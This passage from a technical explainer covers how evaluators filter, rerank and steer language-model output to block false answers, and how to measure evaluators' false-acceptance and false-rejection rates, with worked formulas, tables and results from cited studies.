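3. If the evaluator rejects it, discard it and draw another.
4. After N rejections, release nothing.

We can calculate the chance that this procedure releases a correct answer. Let p be the chance that a candidate for a particular question is correct. As before, t is the share of correct candidates that the evaluator accepts, and f is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. On each draw, the chance that the candidate is correct and accepted is a = tp, and the chance that it is wrong and accepted is f(1 − p). The total chance of acceptance is therefore s = a + f(1 − p).

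The system releases a correct answer on the third draw, for example, if the evaluator rejects the first two candidates and then accepts a correct one, which has a probability of (1 − s)² × a. Adding up the probabilities for draws 1 to N gives:

chance of releasing a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the evaluator accepts an answer within N draws. More draws push the second factor toward 1 but don't change the first, so the chance of success can't exceed a/s. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the same formula holds if the system draws all N candidates at once and picks an accepted one at random.

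Suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. The precision ceiling is 0.54/0.62, or 87%, on an easy question where p is 0.6, and 0.09/0.27, or 33%, on a hard question where p is 0.1. The table shows the results with one draw and with up to ten, and how the results on the hard question change if the evaluator accepts only 2% of wrong candidates.

| Question | f | Draws allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
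|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.6) | 20% | 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| Easy (p = 0.6) | 20% | 10 | 87% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 20% | 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 20% | 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 2% | 1 | 9% | 2% | 89% |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 2% | 10 | 57% | 11% | 32% |

If the system gets only one draw on the hard question, the original evaluator rejects it 73% of the time and the system stays silent. Allowing ten draws lets the system answer nearly every time, but two thirds of the additional answers are false. Cutting f, the rate at which the evaluator accepts false answers, to 2% raises the highest possible chance of a true answer, however many draws are allowed, from 33% to 83%.

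The ceiling can be calculated from the odds that a candidate is correct, which are p to 1 − p before the evaluator sees it. Acceptance multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 4.5 for the original evaluator. For the hard question, this raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2, or 33%. For an accepted answer to that question to be 95% likely to be correct, the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the evaluator would have to multiply them by 171. If t stays at 90%, f can then be no more than about 0.5%. Raising t helps much less, since even increasing it to 100% while f stays at 20% would lift the ceiling only from 33% to 36%.

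Birthdays picked at random are an extreme case. Even with a t of 90% and an f of 1%, an accepted date would be wrong about 80% of the time. When the generator guesses at random, the system needs either a nearly perfect evaluator or a strict limit on the number of draws.

A limit works because the chance of releasing a wrong answer is never more than N × f. With five draws and an f of 2%, that is at most 10%, however hard the question. But the limit also makes the system return no answer more often. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a limit the system needs 1/s draws on average. On the hard question, that is fewer than four draws for the original evaluator and about nine for the stricter one, which rejects many more wrong answers.

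They also analyze a system that draws a fixed batch of candidates and releases one even if the evaluator rejects every candidate it inspects. This is reasonable when any answer is better than none, but it removes the veto on the questions where the evaluator has found nothing to accept.

The formula assumes that draws on the same question are independent and face the same t and f. But an f of 2% overall can still be 100% on a question where the generator always makes the same mistake and the evaluator always accepts it. (Such repeated and shared errors also limit what a builder can gain by asking the evaluator several times.)

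### Unit tests as the evaluator

Stroebl and colleagues tested the precision ceiling using language models as generators of short programs and the unit tests that came with each task as the evaluator. A unit test runs a program on a particular input and checks the output. They then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which were correct.

One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A model's program also turned every number into a whole number, so 2.5 would come out as 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

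When the generator was weaker, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong. In several cases, so many were wrong that a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

Iyengar used the same data to measure f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it rose with generator strength, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because f is a share of wrong programs, while the other figure is a share of accepted programs. Suppose a weak generator is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is right 85% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 15% of the weak generator's accepted programs are wrong, against 5% of the strong one's, because the strong generator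 makes far fewer errors, even though the tests miss a larger share of them. Since f varies with the generator, a builder who switches generators has to measure it again.

Stroebl's group then asked how many attempts a system should make if wrong answers do harm. In their scoring, a system earned one point for releasing a correct program, lost points for releasing a wrong one, and got zero for releasing nothing. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they compared, even if computing were free. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

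The best limit on the number of draws is small. A limit helps because the system faces a mix of questions and can't identify the hard ones. It wouldn't help on a single question considered alone, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same on the first draw as on the hundredth. The system should then continue until it accepts an answer, or never start if an acceptance isn't worth having.

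Suppose half the questions are the easy kind from the table and half are the hard kind, f is 20%, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns:

| Draws allowed | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Net score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5% | 13.0% | 18.5 |
| 2 | 45.0% | 21.1% | 24.0 |
| 3 | 51.3% | 26.5% | 24.9 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 30.2% | 24.4 |
| 10 | 59.5% | 38.4% | 21.1 |

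The system does best with a limit of three draws. By then it has answered about 95% of the easy questions, so the odds are 7 to 1 that a question still unanswered is hard. If the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the reward for a right one, the best limit drops to one draw, and if it is four times the reward, the system should give no answers.

A single accuracy figure for a system is misleading for the same reason. When the number of draws rises from one to ten, the share of released answers that are correct falls from 71% to 61%, although the generator and evaluator stay the same. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of wrong programs among those released rose with the number of attempts. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

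Their evaluator never rejected a correct program, so the measurements were cleaner than most builders can expect. People wrote the tests, and a system that writes its own would probably reject some correct programs.

### Why the highest score can mislead

Reject-and-resample treats all accepted candidates alike. Reranking also uses the differences between their scores, so it ranks a candidate scored 0.99 above one scored 0.7. With many candidates, however, its success depends on how well the evaluator judges the few it scores highest.

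Iyengar's Proposition 3 gives the exact success rate. Sort the scores into bands from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the share of all candidates that score in band b or below, and let c_b be the share of candidates in band b that are correct. The highest of N scores falls in band b if all N scores are in that band or below, but not all are below it. This has a probability of R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. The chance that the released candidate is correct is therefore the sum over all bands of:

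(R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b

As N grows, the highest score becomes almost certain to fall in the top band, so the success rate approaches the share of correct candidates in that band alone.

Suppose a generator's candidates for one question fall into three bands, with these numbers per thousand:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 600 | 14% |
| High | 199 | 98 | 67% |
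| Extreme | 1 | 2 | 33% |

This evaluator is useful because two thirds of the candidates with high scores are right, compared with 30% of all candidates. Reranking releases a correct answer 65% of the time with ten candidates and 58% with 100. With 1,000, the figure falls to 35%, because there is a 95% chance that at least one candidate has an extreme score. A filter that accepts both high and extreme scores is right 65% of the time with up to ten draws, and its success rate rises toward 67% with more draws. Cobbe's group found the same pattern of rise and fall in reranking, with a peak at 400 candidates.

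Reranking would have beaten the filter if the extreme scores had been mostly correct. Iyengar tested reranking with Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many evaluators, and found that it beat filtering on competition mathematics but lost to it on GPQA's science questions. In mathematics, Weaver's top-scoring candidate was right 86–93% of the time, depending on the number of candidates, while filtering with language models as judges was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, Weaver's top choice was right only about 43% of the time, while filtering with a single judgment of each candidate was right 46–49% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this from the evaluator's design, so a builder has to test both methods on the questions they care about.

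Testing reranking requires many sampled answers because the ones that decide the outcome are rare. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) consider a kind of answer that outscores all others but appears only about once in 680 draws. A test with a few dozen answers per question could easily miss it. But it would appear in 9% of batches of 64, and the reranker would select it each time. If these answers were all wrong, they could lower the system's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

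Sarkar and Baichoo calculate that a standard method would need 192,000 answers to 100 questions to measure accuracy to within about three points for every batch size up to 64. Their own method needed 79,133. Most builders can avoid much of this work by keeping batches small. Across 185 combinations of generator, questions and evaluator, the typical system came within about three points of its best accuracy with ten candidates.

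### Planning draws and checks

A builder with a fixed budget has to decide how many candidates to draw, which generator to use and how much checking to do. Iyengar turned the formulas above into a program called SPLIT that plans this. It starts with a pilot, typically 32 answers to each of a set of questions. Each answer is marked right or wrong and also judged by the evaluator. SPLIT uses this data to estimate how difficulty, t and f vary between questions, then predicts the success of each possible plan and picks the best.

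Iyengar tested the approach on published answers from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science and programming. In each test, the planner used half the questions to choose a plan for the other half. In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Each simple rule failed in at least one setting. Always using the strongest generator lost about 12 points on one set of mathematics problems, because small budgets didn't cover even one answer from it. Checking every candidate nine times was never the best plan.

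SPLIT's forecasts are much less accurate than its choices. On those mathematics problems, its largest error for any plan averaged 11 points, but following its predictions lost only about half a point. The loss was small because most of the error is the same for every plan and doesn't change their order. For reranking, extending the curve from the pilot gave better forecasts than Iyengar's formula, because the formula is very sensitive to the few highest scores.

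SPLIT also depends on a pilot that resembles later use. When Iyengar piloted only on older systems, small pilots badly underestimated what newer systems could do. Adding a second generator may also help less than expected, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. For one pair, a calculation that ignored this overlap predicted a gain of five points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

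For a truth veto, the biggest problem with SPLIT is that its objective counts silence as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. In a test on repairing software, an agent's single attempts succeeded 32.5% of the time. Filtering them with a fixed cutoff lowered this to 25.1% because the evaluator rejected some correct repairs, so SPLIT's plan for a single attempt used no evaluator. A builder who cares about false answers would have to subtract a penalty for each one from the objective, as Stroebl's group did. The pilot already provides the measurements needed for this, since the chance of releasing a wrong answer follows from the same formula with f(1 − p) in place of a.

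## Blocking text while it is being written

Filtering and reranking start only after the generator finishes an answer, which wastes computation when the error comes early. If the first sentence of a long biography gives the wrong birthday, the generator still writes the rest and may build further errors on the date. In verifier-guided decoding, an evaluator reads the unfinished text and can stop the answer at the error or steer the generator toward a better continuation.

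Rejecting errors as they appear can greatly reduce the number of calls to the generator. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a generator that writes random binary digits and an evaluator that accepts only a string of zeros. For a string of ten digits, drawing whole strings until one passes takes 10,240 calls to the generator on average, while rejecting each wrong digit as it appears takes 20. These figures include only calls to the generator, and they assume that the evaluator always judges correctly whether the text so far can still become valid.

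Satisfying that assumption is much of the work. In another of their examples, the task is to pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. Checking a finished choice takes only addition, but judging an unfinished one means finding out whether the remaining numbers can make up the difference, which is the same kind of puzzle. An evaluator that could do this perfectly could solve the original puzzle by itself.

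### Predicting how a text will end

A finished statement is true or false, but a prefix, meaning the text so far, is often neither. "Sydney is the capital of" becomes false if the generator adds "Australia" and true if it adds "New South Wales". The evaluator therefore has to estimate how likely the generator is to write a true ending. Knowing that a true ending exists isn't enough, because in ordinary prose one nearly always does. Even "Sydney is the capital of Australia" can continue with "is a common mistake".

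A short calculation shows how to use that prediction. Let P(x) be the generator's probability for the next token x, and let V(x) be the chance that the finished text will be valid if x comes next and the generator writes the rest. If the generator finished the text many times from the same prefix, the share of texts that continued with x and ended up valid would be P(x) × V(x). Adding this up over all possible next tokens gives S, the share of all the texts that are valid. Among the valid texts, the share that continue with x is therefore:

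P(x) × V(x) / S

A system that draws each token with this probability produces each valid answer exactly as often as a system that draws whole answers and discards the invalid ones. The same holds if V(x) is the chance that an imperfect evaluator will accept the finished answer. In that case, the share of correct answers equals the precision ceiling for that question. Steering can reach this ceiling with far less work than resampling, but can't raise the ceiling.

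Early versions of the rule include GeDi, FUDGE (2021) and controlled decoding. GeDi guided one language model with another, while FUDGE and controlled decoding trained a second model to predict the finished text's score from a prefix. All three mostly steered features such as topic and tone, not truth.

To train such a predictor, developers need labels for unfinished text. V and colleagues describe a common way to get them for reasoning problems. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as right if any attempt reaches the right answer. This saves human labor, but it measures whether the model can still solve the problem, not whether the step is true. The label is therefore wrong when the model recovers from a false step or fails to solve the problem after a true one. The labels also depend on which model wrote the endings, so developers who switch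 generators may have to retrain the predictor.

### Blocking impossible tokens

Computer languages have strict grammars, so a program can often detect that a prefix has no valid ending. PICARD, a method from 2021, uses such checks to block tokens that cannot lead to a valid database query. After "SELECT name FROM", for example, it allows a table name but not a second "FROM".

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure, called masking. An incremental parser reads the text so far and lists the tokens that the grammar allows next. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and samples the next token from them. This requires access to the generator's probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time.

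Masking guarantees that finished text follows the grammar, but it treats a token with one improbable valid ending the same as a token that nearly always leads to valid text. Suppose an answer can open with A or B. The generator gives A a probability of 0.9, but only 1% of the continuations it would write after A are valid. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and 90% of those continuations are valid. The mask blocks neither opening because both have some valid ending, so A keeps its 90% probability. The correct rule multiplies each opening's probability by its chance of leading to valid text. This gives A a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so A's probability should be only 0.009/0.099, or about 9%. After choosing A, the masked generator still produces valid text, but text it would almost never have written without the mask.

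In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show this happening in a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of binary digits ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. Whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000, which fits the grammar but doesn't end in 1 as instructed.

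Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the distortion from masking on a scale from 0, where masked output has the correct probabilities, to 1, where the masked and correct distributions don't overlap. The distortion was almost total, at 0.996, for sequences of 16 nested brackets written by the model Qwen3-8B. For small sets of records in JSON, a common data format, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Masking gives the correct probabilities only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending.

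Masking can steer a generator toward guesses that pass a truth veto. An evaluator whose only information is that Kalai's birthday is in autumn would stop the generator from completing "3 July" and push it toward "3 October", which is still a guess. The system also has no natural point at which to abstain, because it keeps choosing among the remaining tokens. A builder could restore abstention by estimating, before the first token, how likely the generator is to produce a valid answer without masking, and releasing nothing if that chance is very low.

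### Learning where the dead ends are

Park's group correct the distortion with a method called ASAp, which estimates each prefix's chance of reaching a valid ending. The estimate starts at 100% for every prefix the grammar allows, so the first draft is the same as a masked one. ASAp then works backward through the draft and lowers the estimate at each point by the probability of the tokens that the mask blocked. In an illustration of the binary example, the model has only a one in 100 million chance of stopping after 00000, so after drafting 00000 once, ASAp almost never opens with 0 again. The estimates never fall below the true chance of a valid ending, and they approach it as drafts accumulate.

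*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp can avoid an error only after encountering it, so when many errors are possible, it is nearly as slow as discarding whole answers. Factual prose can go wrong in far more ways than a five-digit string.

A faster option is to train a small model to predict the dead ends. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and recorded the parser's state at every token. They labeled each token by whether the finished output was valid, then trained a model to predict that label from the parser's state and the next token. On grammars for database queries and for formulas about binary numbers, the difference between the outputs and the correct distribution, by a standard measure, was four to five times smaller than with masking. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking,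 while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

How accurate the predictions have to be depends on how rare valid endings are. Suppose no estimate of V(x) is off by more than δ, and that the average chance of a valid ending, weighted by the masked probabilities, is m. Nie and colleagues prove that if δ is smaller than m, the resulting distribution over next tokens differs from the correct one by at most:

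δ / (m − δ)

In the example with openings A and B, m is 0.099, so if estimates are accurate to within 0.01, A's probability will be off by at most 11 percentage points. If m were 0.001, the same accuracy would guarantee nothing. This is a problem for a truth veto on hard questions, where true endings are rare and the generator most needs guidance. A builder generally can't avoid estimation by computing V(x) exactly, because the same paper proves that for grammars in general this is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, even with a very simple generator.

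### Following several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo works with a group of drafts and moves effort from the bad ones to the good ones. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended it with slower and more informative checks. The system repeats three steps until every draft is finished:

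1. Extend each draft by one token, or by a larger unit such as a line of code, using a mask if there is one.
2. Multiply each draft's weight by the share of the generator's probability that the mask left in place, and by any change in the score from the slower checks.
3. Draw a new set of drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that good drafts are copied and bad ones disappear.

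Suppose the system starts ten drafts in the earlier example, nine opening with A and one with B. At the next token, the mask allows 1% of the generator's probability after A and 90% after B. The nine A drafts have a combined weight of 0.09, and the B draft has a weight of 0.9. When the system draws ten new drafts by weight, about nine will be copies of the B draft, which matches the correct rule. But there is a 35% chance that a set of ten drafts contains no B draft, and copying can't add one. The method also needs the dead end to show up early, because by the last sentence the system has written the A drafts almost to the end.

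The slower checks in Loula's experiments used evidence that a mask can't use. For a program, the system ran each finished line on a test case and looked for errors. For a database query, it checked that each column belonged to one of the tables in the query. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. The table gives the results with ten drafts. The figures for molecules are scores from 0 to 1 for resemblance to a drug, and the other figures are shares of correct answers.

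| Task | Generator alone | With a grammar mask | Sequential Monte Carlo with slower checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal of a plan in formal language | 6.3% | 8.6% | 41.9% |
| Writing data science programs | 21.3% | No mask used | 40.7% |
| Writing database queries | 53.1% | 55.9% | 62.0% |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The models were versions of Llama 3, which are now old. More important for a truth veto, correcting the mask's distortion brought only modest gains, and the slower checks helped more on most tasks. Those checks had very good evidence because the system could simulate the plan or run the program, and a claim about someone's birthday can't be tested that way.

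*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) notes that following many drafts suits parallel hardware but uses more memory. Developers can avoid the extra drafts by training the generator to work within the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that on two of three tasks this training matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text.

### Deleting and rewriting

A system with a single draft can delete the last few tokens and try again. How far back it should go depends on where the error began, which may be well before the token the evaluator rejects. Botta's group tested this on a small model they had trained to write balanced brackets. At points where the model had previously gone wrong, it finished correctly 33% of the time. Deleting one token before continuing raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%.

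They then trained an evaluator to decide when to delete. On 10,000 new prompts of an unusual kind, letting it delete four tokens up to four times reduced errors from 462 to 200. Errors fell less, from 240 to 179, when the generator already avoided improbable tokens.

In a more realistic test, the model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a simple Python function. With backtracking, 71% of the requested tests were both correct and distinct, compared with 66% without an evaluator. This gap is small relative to the variation between runs. An evaluator that followed exact rules reached only 72%, so a better evaluator would hardly have helped. Deleting text only when the evaluator estimated a chance below 10% that it was right worked better than using a 50% threshold.

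If an evaluator judges every step and has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct one, only 37% of correct texts get through 100 steps without a block. Errors in the evaluator's scores can also add up even when no single error is large enough to cause a block, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*.

In one example, a valid text contains only the letters "a" and "b", which should be equally common. Suppose the evaluator scores any text ending in "a" 10% too high. The system then writes "a" about 52.4% of the time. Nobody would notice this in a text of ten letters, but a text of 10,000 would contain about 5,240 "a"s, which would almost never happen by chance. The accumulated error changes which texts the system writes, but they are all still valid, so it doesn't let falsehoods through.

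In another example, the evaluator's score is one token late, so it reflects the quality of the previous token and not the newest one. This is useless for choosing the next token, but it can reveal that the last choice was bad. Rohatgi's group designed a form of backtracking that can use such late information. Their system moves at random between two kinds of action:

- It can add a token, with a weight equal to the generator's probability for that token multiplied by the evaluator's score for the longer text.
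- It can delete the last token, with a weight equal to the evaluator's score for the current text.

With backtracking, the process is more likely to choose an overrated text but also more likely to back out of it, so the errors tend to cancel. Suppose the evaluator gives texts that open with A a 2% chance of reaching a valid ending, when the true chance is 1%. Without backtracking, 17% of the output would open with A when only 9% should. With backtracking, and treating the rest of the text as one token, a draft that has opened with A has a weight of 0.02 for going back and 0.01 for reaching a valid ending, so it goes back two times out of three. If the process runs long enough, A's share of the finished texts returns to 9%. If it stops at the first finished text, as the researchers did in their experiments to save time, A's share is 12%.

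Their main theorem guarantees that the finished texts will have almost exactly the right probabilities. The time needed grows roughly with the cube of the text's length, whereas drawing whole texts can take exponentially long. The theorem makes two assumptions that are hard for a truth veto to meet. First, every score for unfinished text must be within a fixed factor of the true value. Blocking a prefix that could still end well breaks this condition, because it gives a score of zero to a prefix whose true value is positive, so the evaluator should lower the odds of a doubtful prefix rather than forbid it. Second, the system needs an exact check of the finished text, which for factual answers would be a perfect evaluator.

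A second theorem drops the exact check and requires the scores to be accurate only on average. It guarantees only that the system is unlikely to make typical good answers much rarer than they should be, and its upper bound on the running time grows with the fifth power of the length.

In experiments, backtracking generally gave a better mix of valid outputs but took more computing. When a smaller model was given the same task as CodeLlama, writing Python tests, backtracking brought the lengths of the tests closer to the correct distribution, but two other measures showed no clear change. When a small model had to write sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated the sentences written with backtracking as more coherent than those written with a mask. Like the experiments on masking and sequential Monte Carlo, these experiments used code, formal grammars and artificial constraints,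 so they don't show how well the methods would work on factual claims.

### Checking each sentence

In factual prose, an evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty with prefixes by waiting for the end of each sentence. The sentence is usually true or false by then, and the generator hasn't yet written anything that depends on it. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023) used this approach for biographies in *EVER*.

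After the generator writes a sentence, EVER uses a language model to pick out details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turn each into a yes-or-no question. For a sentence about a gymnast, one question might be whether he was born on 2 November 1998. The model answers from memory or a web search and labels each detail as true, false or lacking enough information. EVER corrects false details, rewrites sentences it can't support, and then checks the result again. If a detail still lacks support, EVER abstains when the task is a short answer, but in a biography it keeps the sentence with a "not sure" warning, so it doesn't have a full veto over long texts.

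Kang and colleagues measured the share of claims with support in biographies of 183 people:

| How the system worked | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 36.8% | 71.8% |
| Sentence checks from memory | 46.7% | 75.2% |
| Sentence checks with web search | 76.9% | 94.5% |
| Evidence before writing, no check | 79.4% | 92.7% |
| Evidence before writing, then sentence checks | 86.4% | 95.8% |

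Most of the improvement came from the evidence. Giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the evidence before it wrote helped nearly as much as checking every sentence against a search. Checking still added 3 points for that model and 7 for the weaker one.

It is less clear how much checking during writing helped compared with checking afterward. With web search, EVER did far better than RRAR, which searches for evidence and edits the finished text. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.3% with RRAR, which did not help with obscure people, while EVER's accuracy held steady. But the two methods also search and revise differently. Without search, an older Llama model scored 72.9% with EVER and 71.4% with a method that checked the finished text. These models are all old, and a current system could use a faster signal, such as a probe on the generator's activations, to decide which sentences need a search.

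Checking each sentence as it is written helps most when a long answer has to be entirely correct. Suppose an answer has ten independent sentences, each like the easy question in the resampling example, where the evaluator accepted 62% of candidates and 87% of those were correct. If the system writes whole answers until the evaluator accepts all ten sentences in one, it needs about 119 drafts, or 1,190 sentences. If it replaces each rejected sentence before moving on, it needs about 16 sentences. With either method, only about a quarter of the released answers contain no errors.

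## Measuring the evaluator's mistakes

Filtering, reranking and steering all depend on t and f, the shares of correct and wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. A builder can't work these out from the verdicts alone, so someone has to label a sample of answers by other means. In the earlier table of 100 answers, the evaluator accepted 69, and 6 of those were wrong. A worse evaluator paired with a worse generator could produce the same total. If 60 answers were correct and the evaluator accepted 85% of those and 45% of the rest, it would also accept 69, but 18 of them would be wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers who train a generator on an evaluator's verdicts face the same problem, because they generally can't detect the errors that the evaluator accepts from what they observe during training.

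### Sampling and labeling

The sample should consist of the generator's own answers, since planted errors may be easier to catch. A purely random sample contains few wrong answers to easy questions and few correct answers to hard ones. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question from each model and gave the evaluators eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible.

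Balancing the sample makes both rates easier to estimate for each question, but a simple average over questions then misstates f. Suppose the generator gets an easy question wrong 10% of the time and a hard one wrong 90% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 10% of the wrong answers to the easy question and 50% of those to the hard one. The simple average is 30%. But if users ask both questions equally often, 90% of the wrong answers are to the hard question, so the evaluator accepts 46% of all wrong answers.

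Difficulty affects false rejections too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, reports that evaluators in the experiment by Zhou's group rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A builder should therefore estimate both error rates separately for each level of difficulty and each topic.

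The labels must not come from the evaluator or from a model that is likely to share its mistakes. For birthdays, they can come from official records. For mathematics, researchers usually have a program compare the final answer with an answer key, but such programs often reject correct answers in an unexpected format. These mistakes can make a good evaluator seem much worse than it is. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, but the program labels 9 of those as wrong, so 19 answers are labeled wrong in total. An evaluator that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones will accept 8 or 9 of the 19, so its measured f is about 45% instead of 5%. The distortion grows as the generator improves, because real errors become a smaller share of the answers labeled wrong.

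A person can fix this by reading every answer that the evaluator accepted but the program labeled wrong. In one study of programming tasks, cited by Gupta and Joshi, only about half of such apparent false acceptances were real.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided labeling by rewriting known answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period, so any rejection must be a mistake. Four widely used programs for checking mathematics answers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. For one program, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. A builder could test a truth evaluator the same way, for example by writing the same date as "12 May" and "May 12th".

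Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections, because a program that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise seem to have an f of zero. One of the four programs gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but was right about all the others. More seriously, the same program ignored differences of up to 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. When Xin tested it with answers that were off by one, its false acceptance rate averaged 16.0%, but it rejected all of them if the correct number was below 10,000 and accepted all of them otherwise.

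### How many wrong answers a test needs

If an evaluator accepts a share f of wrong answers, the chance that it rejects all of n independent wrong answers is (1 − f)^n. If f is 1% and n is 300, this chance is 4.9%. So if the evaluator rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, the builder can be 95% confident only that f is below about 1%. More generally, with no false acceptances among n wrong answers, the 95% upper bound on f is about 3/n.

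Showing that f is very low takes many wrong answers. The hard question in the resampling example required an f of at most 0.5%. To demonstrate that, the builder has to test the evaluator on about 600 wrong answers with no false acceptances, or about 950 with one. A generator that is wrong 10% of the time has to write 6,000 answers to produce 600 wrong ones, and the builder needs another 6,000 for each additional topic that requires the same assurance.

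When the evaluator accepts some wrong answers, the Wilson interval, a standard method that Xin uses, gives a range for f. For example, if the evaluator accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers, the range is 13% to 29%.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but several attempts at one question often contain the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an answer checker's errors on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53. If the average correlation is ρ, then k answers carry as much information as this many independent ones:

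k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Eight attempts at a question then give about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. A test with 300 wrong answers, eight to a question, is equivalent to one with only about 64 independent wrong answers, and the limit on f rises from 1% to nearly 5%. It is therefore better to spread the labels over more questions.

### What audits have found

Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi collected these measurements:

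| Evaluator | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching program, on competition mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, on the same problems | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The matching program rejects any answer it can't match to the key, and a wrong answer rarely matches by accident. But nobody has a key to the questions users ask, so the program can't serve as a truth veto in everyday use and mainly supplies labels.

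Some judges accept answers with no content. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. These models are old, but the test is easy enough to run on any new judge.

An evaluator's type doesn't determine whether it errs more by accepting or by rejecting. AceMath is a model, yet it mostly errs by rejecting. When people write too few software tests, the tests tend to accept incorrect code. But in one audit of tests that language models wrote for code repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

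In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency on a larger scale. They had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks, such as fixing a bug or carrying out a bank customer's request with software tools. They ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. GPT-6-astra did best overall, accepting 67% of valid solutions and rejecting 95% of invalid ones.

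In the records that Yin's group analyzed, 88–96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, which these averages don't show. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra left a harmless lookup out of its list of permitted tools, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model tried to test the program with a solution that didn't use the lookup, but even that test never passed. In other cases the tests passed because the model tried only solutions that fit its own mistaken assumptions. A builder can catch many of these failures by running the program on a few different kinds of correct solutions from another source.

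The test set needs checking as well. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original materials had faults. In 35 of those, the original checker counted skipped tests as passes. In one check, they remove a single requirement from a working evaluator and see whether its verdict on any test case changes. If none changes, the test set can't detect an evaluator that lacks that requirement.

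### When the generator improves

Even a careful measurement goes out of date when the generator changes. In the experiment by Zhou's group, the evaluator caught 68% of a weak generator's errors but only 17% of a strong one's.

Suppose a builder measures an f of 32% with the weak generator, then switches to one that is right 90% of the time. If t is 95%, the builder would use the old f to predict that 3.6% of released answers will be wrong. If f has risen to 83%, the true figure is about 9%. The system has probably improved overall, but it releases more than twice as many wrong answers as the builder expects.

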